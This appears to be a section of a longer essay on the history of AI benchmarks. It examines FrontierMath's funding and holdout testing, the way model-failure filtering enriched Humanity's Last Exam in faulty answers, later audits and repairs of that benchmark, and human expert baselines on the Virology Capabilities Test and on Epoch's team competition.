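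The proper safeguard was the holdout set. Besiroglu's first reply read as though it existed, but Glazer wrote that Epoch was still developing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Glazer as saying he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout problems. Epoch's later tests of OpenAI's models gave different results from the company's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests this could be because OpenAI used a more powerful setup, more computing time, or a different selection of problems (180 in OpenAI's runs and 290 in Epoch's).

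Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a more direct comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. By then the benchmark also included Tier 4, a harder set of problems from 2025.

| | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Score where OpenAI has the solution | Score on the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
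| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI's models had gained a lot from the solutions, they should do worse on the holdout. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on it in Tiers 1 to 3 and better in Tier 4, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the holdout has only 53 problems, so a ten-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 points. The comparison also does not cover o3.

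Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they joined, to disclose sponsors publicly, and to contact existing contributors individually. It kept OpenAI as the sponsor of Tier 4, but disclosed both the funding and the data access on the page inviting mathematicians to the Tier 4 meeting. A later project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, belongs to Epoch alone.

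### Writing Tier 4 against o4-mini

Tier 4 originally consisted of 50 research-level problems. Epoch first wrote to mathematicians and offered them money, but this went badly. Aravind Asok, a mathematician at the University of Southern California, recalls in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025) that many had never heard of the sender and didn't find the offer credible, or weren't interested in the money. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that the offer was $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model couldn't solve.

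To speed things up, Epoch invited mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend in May 2025, paying for their travel and giving them a $1,500 stipend. It advertised the meeting on social media and e-mailed people directly, and some applicants had to interview with Glazer and write a trial problem. About thirty people came, mostly from California, and many already knew one another. Asok rejects the magazine's description of the meeting as secret, since the non-disclosure agreement covered only the problems.

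Each participant was supposed to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. The rules requiring checkable, unguessable answers were largely unchanged, and any scripts needed to find the answer had to run in under an hour on ordinary hardware. The participants worked in five groups: number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, topology and geometry, and combinatorics.

Few of the invited mathematicians knew beforehand what a model would find hard, so they spent most of the first day watching models attempt their drafts. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, brought a problem that he thought experts would recognise as an open question suitable for a PhD. o4-mini solved it in about ten minutes. In other cases, the model's visible reasoning showed that it had solved a much simpler related problem that happened to have the same answer, so the author knew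 which shortcut to close. A model could also respond differently to the same algebraic geometry problem when the author stated it in terms of rings instead of geometric shapes, although a human specialist moves easily between the two.

The organisers also wanted problems that future models would find hard. If a model seemed close to a solution, participants tended to assume that its successor would solve the problem. By the end of the weekend they had ten problems that o4-mini had failed to solve, in addition to those from earlier in the project. Bartosz Naskręcki, of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, told Research in Poland (2025) that the solution to his problem was 13 dense pages long and called it "my buried scientific work".

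The advertisement for Tiers 1 to 3 encouraged question writers to experiment with AI systems, but neither the advertised pay nor the published rules required a model to fail. For Tier 4, the reward depended on a model failing. The Tier 4 score of o4-mini therefore means little, just as BERT's zero meant little on the questions written to fool it. OpenAI's other models may also be at some disadvantage if they make mistakes similar to o4-mini's.

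The checking was also not fully independent. Participants strengthened their problems with the colleagues closest to their research area, who were also the people best placed to find faults. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists one judge for each of the five fields. The number theory judge was Ono, who was writing number theory problems that weekend and also worked for Epoch as a freelance consultant.

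### Can a number stand in for a proof?

Most research mathematics consists of proofs, but FrontierMath doesn't require any. Asok compares the model that reached a right answer by solving a simpler problem to a student who gets "the right answer for the wrong reason", and says a marker would fail the solution. Many participants in Berkeley told him that they wouldn't count solving their problems as understanding.

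The best defence of the format is *FrontierMath* (2024), a blog post by Evan Chen (vEnhance), an IMO coordinator who has written questions for Epoch. An IMO problem should need a creative idea, little calculation and no advanced knowledge. Its answer, if it has one, is often easy to guess but hard to prove, so somebody has to read the proof. FrontierMath problems should also need a creative idea, but they can require heavy calculation and advanced knowledge, because a model can run code and draw on the literature. The problem's author can therefore ask for the output of an algorithm that nobody could write without the idea. Chen admits that this is not a perfect replacement for a proof, but says the organisers were "pretty ruthless" in rejecting problems whose answers a solver could guess by extending a pattern.

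In another published sample, the format works as Chen describes. The problem asks how many essentially different sets of four 1,000-by-1,000 matrices satisfy a list of equations. The equations describe, in disguised form, the ways to rearrange five objects. A solver who recognises this can reduce the problem to counting the ways to write 1,000 as a sum of 1s, 4s, 5s and 6s, with two kinds each of 1, 4 and 5. The answer is 625,243,878,951, and it's hard to see how anyone would find it without that insight. The problem about the prime 9811 is weaker in this respect, because a good hunch and a short program are enough to solve it.

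A correct answer is usually good evidence that the model found the key idea or something close to it, but much weaker evidence that it could have justified each step. The model may not have needed to be creative, either. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* that it is unclear how well FrontierMath tests creative problem solving, because a model that knows enough of the literature has less to invent. The techniques a problem needs are often in print, even when the problem's author doesn't know it.

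## 2024 to early 2026: Humanity's Last Exam, filtering by model failure, and wrong answers

Epoch AI chose the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath. Two months before it announced that benchmark, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) started a much larger one and invited anyone to contribute. Scale AI is a company that supplies data to AI developers, and CAIS is a non-profit research organisation. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), the open call of 16 September, asked experts in all fields to help build the hardest public AI benchmark in the world. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) ended up with 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, from abstract algebra to Biblical Hebrew. Mathematics makes up 41% of it.

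### What contributors stood to gain

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anybody with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions.

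HLE's prize money works out at $200 per public question, about what GPQA paid to have one question written and checked. But GPQA paid all its writers, whereas at most 550 HLE questions could win a prize. Most successful HLE contributors were instead rewarded with a place in a very long author list, and the organisers paid nothing for tens of thousands of unsuccessful drafts.

Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, Scale AI funded the prizes, and people from both organisations judged the questions, with their decisions final. A question was eligible only once AI models had failed it, and the prizes went to the eligible questions the organisers liked best. They did not depend on other experts reaching the same answer, as GPQA's bonuses did.

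### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

A contributor submitted a question, its reference answer and a worked solution, which HLE calls the rationale. The answer was either short and exact, such as a number or a name, or a choice from at least five options. The website then sent the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. To pass this check, an exact-answer question had to be answered incorrectly by every model, while a multiple-choice question could be answered correctly by one, because that model might have guessed.

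| Stage | Number left | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts against the models | 70,000 | |
| Submissions that the models failed | 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after the first review round | 6,000 | 46% |
| Final public set | 2,500 | 42% |

Some of the 6,000 candidates went into a private set, so the last step was less selective than 42% suggests. The organisers keep this set to test whether developers have tuned their models to the public questions.

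In the first review round, one to three people with a graduate degree in the field read each submission, scored it and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and reviewers they had trained picked the final questions from those with good scores.

Neither round required anyone to solve the problem. According to the first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify the whole rationale if this would take more than five minutes. The instructions allowed three to five minutes for a review. Reviewers were mainly supposed to judge whether a question followed the guidelines, for instance whether it was precise and had a single answer that a web search wouldn't turn up.

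At three to five minutes per review, and one to three reviews for each of the 13,000 submissions, the first round alone took between 650 and 3,250 hours. Solving every submission would have taken 13,000 hours at an hour each, and an hour is not long for a research-level problem. But the organisers could have checked only the 2,500 finalists, which at the same rate would have taken 2,500 hours, within the range of what the quick reviews took. They did have people solve some questions in full, but only in samples of 200.

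The organisers relied on the public for the rest. Scale AI released a first version with 3,000 questions, then ran a "bug bounty" until 21 March 2025 that paid people for reporting serious errors. Anyone who posted an error publicly instead was disqualified. The organisers cut the public set to 2,500 by removing questions that were faulty or easy to look up.

### What got past the models

Cesare Ardito, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, describes the process from a contributor's perspective in the blog post *Humanity's last exam*. Ardito liked the prizes and the website, which tested each draft question on three basic models and, if they all failed, on two advanced ones. It was the best interface Ardito had seen for casual experiments with language models.

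Ardito's first drafts were group theory problems for a good undergraduate, and the models solved them. Ardito then moved on to master's-level material. The basic models failed most of these questions, but o1 solved them on the first try. Field theory looked promising because the answers can be large numbers and similar questions can have very different answers, but none of the field theory questions passed the filter.

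Questions from Ardito's own PhD subject, modular representation theory, finally worked. Someone once described the subject as "a very big deal for a very small number of people". Ardito insists that these questions were no harder than the master's-level ones. They were only less common, and texts about them were presumably also less common in the models' training data.

So the filter selected for obscure questions as well as difficult ones. Questions on subjects that few people write about are harder to check, because few people can tell whether the stored answer is right. Even when an open call brings in a thousand contributors, each question can have only a handful of people competent to review it, and they may not be among the reviewers.

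Ardito also noticed that some of the models' correct answers were guesses with nonsensical reasoning. The organisers encouraged contributors to change such questions so that the guess would fail. Ardito managed this only once, and that question was one of the two that got into the benchmark.

In three cases the AI found a better answer than the one Ardito had in mind. It is unclear from the post whether the AI's final number was better or it reached the same number more neatly. If the numbers differed, the website would have recorded a failure by the model and prompted Ardito to submit the question.

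### Why a model filter collects faulty items

Suppose contributors write 1,000 draft questions, and 50 of them have a wrong reference answer. A model that solves one of those 50 correctly will disagree with the reference answer, and so will a model that makes some other mistake, so all 50 pass the filter. If the models solve 90% of the 950 sound drafts, the filter removes those and keeps the other 95. The share of faulty drafts therefore rises from 5% to 34% (50 of 145), because the filter removes most of the sound drafts and none of the faulty ones.

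In general, if a share $e$ of drafts is faulty and the models solve a share $p$ of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-p)}$$

Reviewers can then remove some of the faulty items. The table assumes that 5% of drafts are faulty before review, and that each reviewer catches 70% of the remaining faulty items and never rejects a sound one.

| Sound drafts that models solve | Faulty after the filter | After one reviewer | After two reviewers |
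|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 90% | 34% | 14% | 5% |
| 98% | 72% | 44% | 19% |

A filter that removes 90% of the sound items multiplies the ratio of faulty to sound items by 10, and a reviewer who catches 70% of the faulty items multiplies it by 0.3. To restore the original drafts' error rate, a reviewer has to catch the same share of faulty items as the filter removed of sound ones, which is 90% in the third row and 98% in the fourth. Rejecting items because they are dull or badly written doesn't lower the error rate unless those items are also wrong more often.

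The problem therefore gets worse as models improve. If the same contributors write with the same care against a stronger model, $p$ goes up, and a larger share of the surviving items is faulty. So making a benchmark harder in this way also requires better checking, and harder items take longer to check.

The formula can be applied to HLE, where about 19% of the 70,000 attempts got past the models. If 5% of attempts had a wrong answer, then about 27% of the 13,000 submissions did. If a reviewer then caught 70% of the faulty submissions, about 10% of the remaining ones would still be faulty. Somebody who reads a solution for five minutes probably catches far fewer. However, the attempts include repeated versions of the same question and a good deal of playing around, so they don't exactly match the drafts in the formula.

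The assumption that models always fail faulty items is also too strong. A model can make the same mistake as the question's author, or guess which reading of an ambiguous question the author had in mind, and then the filter removes the item. If models matched the stored answer on a fifth of the faulty drafts, though, the 34% in the third row would fall only to 30%. Phang and colleagues had seen the same effect of filtering in ordinary language tests, where crowd workers agreed less about the questions that remained.

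HLE's first scores were very low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. They were above zero because a model can fail a question when a contributor tries it and get it right on a later run. DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in the filtering, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, by contrast, an outside model far outscored the one annotators were trying to fool. DeepSeek-R1's low score suggests that HLE's questions don't just exploit the quirks of the models used in the filter. But wrong reference answers would produce the same pattern, because they count against every model equally.

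### FutureHouse checks the chemistry and biology answers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the 321 questions without images. An agent called Crow searched the scientific literature for evidence about each answer and its rationale, and independent experts also assessed answers. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%. Whether the other 20% were correct depended on how one interpreted the question.

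One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that physicists have made only five atoms of it, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that it may be too reactive to count as noble. Published tables of the noble gases on Earth leave it out. The question looks designed to trick a model, which would naturally answer with one of the gases in the tables.

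Another question is how long a pharmacist may keep using a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the official American standard as allowing one hour for vials but requiring ampules to be used immediately, and an outside expert agreed. The auditors also found an online presentation slide that could easily mislead a reader. If the contributor had relied on something like it, a five-minute review would have been unlikely to catch the mistake, because the rationale cites the right standard and sounds well informed.

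FutureHouse blamed the wrong answers on the need to beat the models, which it thought had led to many "gotcha" questions that confused their own writers and reviewers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

The audit also has weaknesses. FutureHouse tested HLE with the kind of product it builds, and an answer that a paper contradicts may still be right, because the paper may be wrong.

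A selection effect also makes the literature look worse for HLE than it would for an ordinary set of questions. The organisers looked for questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. A model's answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer, so this step removed questions whose answers the literature plainly confirms and kept those whose answers it contradicts. This is another filter of the kind in the formula, though a small one, because the organisers looked at each question before removing it. The remaining questions may well include many true answers that are hard to confirm, but they will also include a disproportionate number of false ones.

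### The organisers' count, and the dissenting reviewer

The organisers had measured their error rate before the release. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full. Organisers, question authors and students discussed each apparent error until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised similar questions throughout the set, such as those that depended on rounded numbers or came from authors with few accepted submissions. They repeated the exercise with 200 new questions, which gave a final "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public set. With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21%.

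The *Nature* paper calls this level of disagreement normal for well-known machine-learning benchmarks. But the four it cites for comparison are collections of everyday questions and sentences, such as questions about photographs. None of them came with HLE's claim that every question has a known answer that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If 15% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 85%.

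Contributors didn't have to be especially careless to produce such a figure. Assuming 15.4% of the final set was faulty and 19% of attempts got past the models, the formula implies that about 3% of attempts were faulty if reviewers caught none of the faults, and about 7% if they caught 70%.

After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers did another review of biology, chemistry and health questions, this time with several experts per question and a chance for the author to respond. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%. They said that both this rule and the resulting rate were close to FutureHouse's.

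Their case for several reviewers is reasonable. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed, and this showed that the question's author was right. Counting every objection also inflates the figure. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound question in 20, three reviewers together will object to 14% of the sound questions.

However, discussion can also lead to errors in the other direction. The author has usually thought about the question for longer than anyone else and has an interest in keeping it. Reviewers may give in to a confident explanation, as some of GPQA's validators may have done. The organisers also had an interest in defending their benchmark.

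The two sides' findings are closer than the headlines suggested. Both found that about 25% to 30% of the answers in these subjects are contradicted by at least one expert or published paper. By the organisers' count, about seven in ten of those objections held up after discussion. Whether the other three in ten count as faults depends on what one wants from the benchmark. A question is fine if the objector had simply overlooked a paper, but if two competent specialists understand it and still disagree, it lacks the single answer that HLE's rules require, even if its author has the better argument. Counting such questions as faulty could make the 18% estimate too low.

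The organisers also said that some questions come from their contributors' laboratory experience, which outsiders often can't confirm from the literature. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise that answers are easy to verify, and it leaves everyone else taking the question writer's word for the answers. HLE's rules allow questions based on unpublished research, which the Leipzig workshop later banned.

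They also said that some of the outside reviewers had misunderstood the multiple-choice questions, where the aim can be to find the most plausible option, not one that a source confirms. They may have had in mind questions like one FutureHouse disputed, about which of several foods scientists have recorded adult snakeflies eating. The reference answer is nectar, but FutureHouse couldn't find any such record. Most of the other options are species from New Zealand, which has no snakeflies, so a solver can rule them out and is left with nectar or fungus. This makes nectar a good bet, but it does little to show that scientists have recorded snakeflies eating it, and a model that picks nectar by elimination has shown more skill at taking tests than knowledge of snakeflies.

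### HLE-Verified

Earlier audits had each covered a few hundred questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 in *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, the Chinese company that competes on HLE with its Qwen models.

They checked the question, the reference answer and the rationale separately. Outside experts first judged each of the three, and several models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then reviewed those judgments and attempts. They accepted an item unchanged only if there was positive reason to think that the question and the answer were right. Repeated failures by strong models could trigger another review, but agreement among models did not count as proof.

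In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the items that seemed fixable, and models proposed repairs too. Alibaba's experts chose among the proposals or combined them, changing each question as little as possible and keeping what it was meant to test. Most of the experts had or were working towards a master's or a PhD in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine or computer science, and the repairs were limited to those fields.

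The team found 668 items sound as they stood, repaired 1,143, and could not settle 689. The last two groups make up nearly three quarters of HLE, but not all of their items are wrong. The repaired group includes items where only the rationale needed fixing, which does not affect scores, and "uncertain" items are those where nobody involved could tell whether they were correct.

One repaired mathematics item required a formula for the dimension of a certain space of differential forms on $n$-dimensional projective space. Standard theory gives this dimension as the difference of two simpler counts, $(n+1)^2 - (n+1)(n+2)/2 = n(n+1)/2$. The stored answer was a different formula, and testing it on small values of $n$ was enough to show that it was wrong.

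A computer science item is less clear-cut. It concerns speculative decoding, which saves time by having a faster model draft text that the main model accepts or rejects piece by piece. The question is how often the main model should accept a draft if the same model does both jobs. HLE's answer was less than 100% of the time, because the hardware does the arithmetic slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. An engineer who has run this test on real hardware might prefer the original answer. The change treats the question as one about theory, but someone else could have read it as one about real hardware.

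Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The scores below are averages over five attempts at each question (mean@5). The last two columns cover only items where the repair changed the question or the answer.

| Model | Whole set, original | Whole set, repaired | Changed items, original | Changed items, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
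| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

These models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Repairing HLE raised every score by 8 to 12 points but left the order of the models unchanged, except that Opus 4.5 and Qwen were no longer tied. The faults had therefore distorted the models' scores more than their ranking.

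The table also shows roughly how many items had a fault that mattered for scoring. The gain on the whole set should equal the gain on the changed items multiplied by their share of the set. Gemini gained 7.78 points on the whole set and 29.94 on the changed items, which implies that the changed items make up 26% of the set. The gains for four other models also imply 26%, and those for the remaining two imply 24% and 29%. So the team changed the question or the answer in about a quarter of the items without images. Some of those changes only fixed broken notation, but scores rose too much for most of them to have been cosmetic. The share of changed items is well above the organisers' 15.4%, even without counting any errors among the uncertain items.

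The repaired items were also easier than the others, at least for the weaker models. Grok scored 43% on them, but only about 24% on the items whose question and answer had not changed. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and about 40%, respectively. The filter formula would predict this. A sound question had to be hard to get into HLE, but an easy question could get in if its reference answer was wrong, because models would "fail" it until the answer was corrected.

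Some of the repaired answers may also match what models tend to say without being correct, because models helped to find the faulty items and propose new answers. Experts made the final decisions, but only after seeing the models' proposals. The uncertain items are all among the unchanged ones, and probably lower the scores on that group too. The procedure was also better at finding errors that had lowered models' scores than errors that had raised them, since a model's answer wasn't flagged when it matched a wrong answer in the key. The true effect on scores is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

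The repairs also changed a second finding about HLE. The *Nature* paper reported that models are badly overconfident, as they often said they were very sure of answers that were marked wrong. Some of those answers were in fact right. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 63 to 28. On the whole set it fell only from 45 to 36, so most of the overconfidence was real. Models also became more confident once a faulty question had been reworded, by between 2 and 11 points on average. Zhai and colleagues suggest that unusually low confidence could help to find questions with something missing, which would be an easy way to decide where scarce reviewers should look first. It would not help to find wrong reference answers to clearly worded questions, which were the most common kind of answer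 fault in every field they repaired.

The 689 uncertain items remain in HLE, each now labeled with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. They are spread unevenly across subjects. Among the items that failed the first stage, experts could confirm that the question was well posed for more than 92% in mathematics but 30% in physics, where nearly all the rest were uncertain rather than wrong. That difference probably reflects the physicists available to Alibaba as much as the questions.

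## 2025: testing specialists on one another's questions

The shortage of specialists that left 689 HLE items unsettled also makes it hard to find out how well people do on such tests. Nobody who wrote or reviewed a question can be tested on it, and a colleague from a nearby subfield may not know the answer. In a subfield of four people, an item with one author and one reviewer leaves two possible test-takers, and adding a second reviewer leaves one. The Leipzig workshop let all its contributors read one another's questions, so none of them could have taken the test fairly. GPQA's figure of 65% for expert accuracy came from the reviewers whose answers helped to select its questions.

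In 2025 two projects recruited people specifically to take their tests. One gave virologists questions written by other virologists, and the other had mathematicians work in teams.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. It comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* lists SecureBio's partners on the test as the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC.

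SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that e-mail brought in many participants, but that the project was hard to explain in a message to a stranger. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with its mathematicians. Talking to dozens of virologists at their annual conference worked well. Recruits needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had almost six years on average.

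Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each one double-blind. SecureBio also removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

For the human baseline, each virologist declared their areas of expertise and received questions matched to those areas. They had neither written nor reviewed these questions, as reported in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). The virologists could also use the internet, according to the summary *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. They scored 22.1% on average.

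| Model | Score on all of VCT | Share of experts it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% | 100% |

The last column compares the model with each expert on that expert's own questions, which is fairer than comparing the model's 43.8% on the whole test with the experts' 22.1% on selected parts of it. The first three rows are from 2025. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found it was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken the test.

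Scores have continued to rise. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for that model, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. This puts it level with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of SecureBio's chart. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology filters switched off and excluded any questions it refused to answer. The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a revision that is harder to answer using shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its lead over the experts.

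The models' percentiles suggest that the expert group may have had 36 members. In a group of that size, GPT-4o (53rd percentile) would have beaten 19 experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro (67th) 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (75th) 27, Gemini 2.5 Pro (81st) 29, o1 (89th) 32 and o3 (94th) 34. No smaller group fits all six percentiles, unless ties count as half a win. AI Frontiers gives o3's percentile as 95, which wouldn't fit a group of 36. If the group did have 36 members, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such virologists that o3 would beat runs from about 81% to 99%.

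An individual expert's score can be even less certain. If an expert would get 22% on a very long test, their score on ten questions has a standard error of 13 percentage points. On another SecureBio biology test, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

### What a score of 22% means

The virologists' score of 22% on matched questions understates their knowledge of their own specialty, partly because SecureBio's multiple-response format requires a test-taker to select all the correct options. Suppose a question has five options, and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The expert would then get $0.74^5$, or 22%, of such questions right, while guessing would score 3%. On the same assumption, o3's 43.8% corresponds to 85% per option, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% to about 91%. Both models still do better than the experts,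 but the gap per option is much smaller.

The questions were also meant to be hard. Contributors drew on niche problems from their own experiments, and the screening removed questions whose answers an outsider could look up. A virologist may have used a method for years without running into the problem that a colleague wrote about.

This is partly a problem of matching experts to questions. The virologists chose their own specialties, and a category broad enough to contain several questions will include techniques that a given expert has rarely used. Self-assessment adds some error, since recruits needed only one year of research to qualify as experts. Narrower matching would probably raise the experts' scores, but each person would answer fewer questions, which would make the results noisier.

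Wrong reference answers can't explain most of the experts' low score. GPT-6.2 Astra matches about 61% of the reference answers, so at most about 39% can be wrong, unless the model makes the same mistakes as the question writers. Even if all of those were wrong and the experts matched none of them, the experts would have scored only about 36% on the rest. Some are probably wrong, though, since SecureBio noticed a few cases where AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key. SecureBio said this had made it think about how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

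The low score also makes it unclear how reviewers checked the answers. If they had needed to find the stored answer on their own, and had succeeded as rarely as the test-takers did, a single reviewer would have passed about 110 of 500 drafts. Yet 322 questions survived, even after screening by non-experts. The reviewers may have known the material better than the test-takers, or they may mostly have judged and edited answers they could already see, since double-blind review hides names but can leave answers visible. In that case, their approval would be weaker evidence than two independent solutions, because agreeing with a plausible answer is much easier than producing it.

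SecureBio's explanation is that each reference answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, which individuals are surprisingly bad at identifying. Models may do better because their training data contains the views of many specialists. This is plausible, but it means that VCT partly measures the ability to predict what a small panel agreed on. That hardly matters if the panel was right, but if several answers were defensible, it disadvantages experts who take a sound but unusual approach.

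Time and working conditions matter too. SecureBio says laboratory researchers show colleagues their images and notebooks and ask several people for advice, which a virologist answering alone can't do. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* recorded a $37,000 grant to test a group of experts working together on VCT, which is closer to how a laboratory solves such problems.

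Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, considered VCT much more informative than two other biology benchmarks that AI companies often use. But they thought high scores on any such test were ambiguous, because question sets leave out much of the complexity of real work. Experts who run working laboratories scored only 22% on VCT, which supports this caution.

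### Eight teams at MIT

Epoch AI tested people in groups from the start. For its FrontierMath competition in 2025, it brought about forty people to MIT. Some had or were working towards a graduate degree in mathematics, and others were undergraduates with very strong competition records. Epoch divided them into eight teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The top three teams won between $400 and $1,000, and everyone else received $150.

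Epoch AI chose the problems to suit the participants, because it wanted to compare reasoning, and no human can match a model's breadth of knowledge. Seven were general problems that a good undergraduate could attempt. The other sixteen were research-level problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch dropped an eighth general problem because its author was one of the participants.

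The eight teams scored between 13% and 26% on the 23 problems, with an average of 19%. Their combined score, which counts every problem that at least one team solved, was 8 out of 23, or 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its medium reasoning setting, solved 5 problems, or 22%, and at least one team also solved each of those.

The model o4-mini beat the average team by only about half a problem and fell well short of the teams' combined score. With 23 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 7% to 44%, which includes both the team average and the combined score.

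The combined score gives people an advantage because it counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams gets it right, even if the other seven submit wrong answers and nobody could have known beforehand which team to believe. This is like pass@8, whereas o4-mini had one attempt at each problem, so the fair comparison would be with o4-mini's pass@8. Adding more teams can also raise the combined score but never lower it.

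The average has the opposite fault, because every team had at least one specialist but none had specialists in all four advanced subjects. When a team without a topologist fails a topology problem, that is little evidence of how hard the problem is for topologists. SecureBio matched questions to each person, while Epoch matched them only to the participants as a whole. Epoch could have come closer to SecureBio's method by scoring each problem only for teams with a specialist in its subject, though this would have left even less data.

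Luck seems to have played a fairly small part in the combined score. If each of the eight teams had had an independent 19% chance on every problem, together they would have solved about 81% of them. Instead they solved eight of the 23 problems (35%), and the average team solved more than half of those eight, so the teams were mostly succeeding on the same problems.

Epoch also tried to estimate how people would do on the full benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition, compared with 40% of FrontierMath at the time, so Epoch reweighted the results by difficulty. It looked separately at eight problems that needed no more than an undergraduate background.

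| Problems counted | Average team | o4-mini | All teams combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 19% | 22% | 35% |
| All 23, reweighted | 30% | 37% | 52% |
| Eight with undergraduate background | about 50% | about 50% | 75% |

Epoch concluded from the reweighted figures that the most informative human baseline was between 30% and 50%. The same method puts o4-mini at 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark. The easier competition problems may have been unusually easy for their level. If the reweighting inflated the human scores by the same factor, the range would be about 15% to 27%. That correction is crude, because people and models may not find the same problems easy, but it suggests that 30% to 50% is too high.

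Epoch suspected that people would improve substantially with more time, whereas AI performance had levelled off on other tasks. A team of four had 18 person-hours, or about 47 minutes per problem if its members worked separately. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each problem.

Newer models make these distinctions less important. GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 50% overall on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, which is at the top of Epoch's range for people, and stronger models have come out since.

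### What a fair baseline needs

A small field has to reserve some specialists as test-takers before question writing begins. In the earlier example, twenty specialists had time for 50 items with one full review each. If two other specialists from the group also spent four hours each attempting every item, there would be time for only 33 items. A baseline therefore takes as much time as a second full review.

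Better checking partly makes up for this drawback. If two well-matched specialists independently reach the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the question needs to be rechecked. But if the organisers use these results to decide which questions to keep, they need new test-takers for the baseline, as with GPQA.

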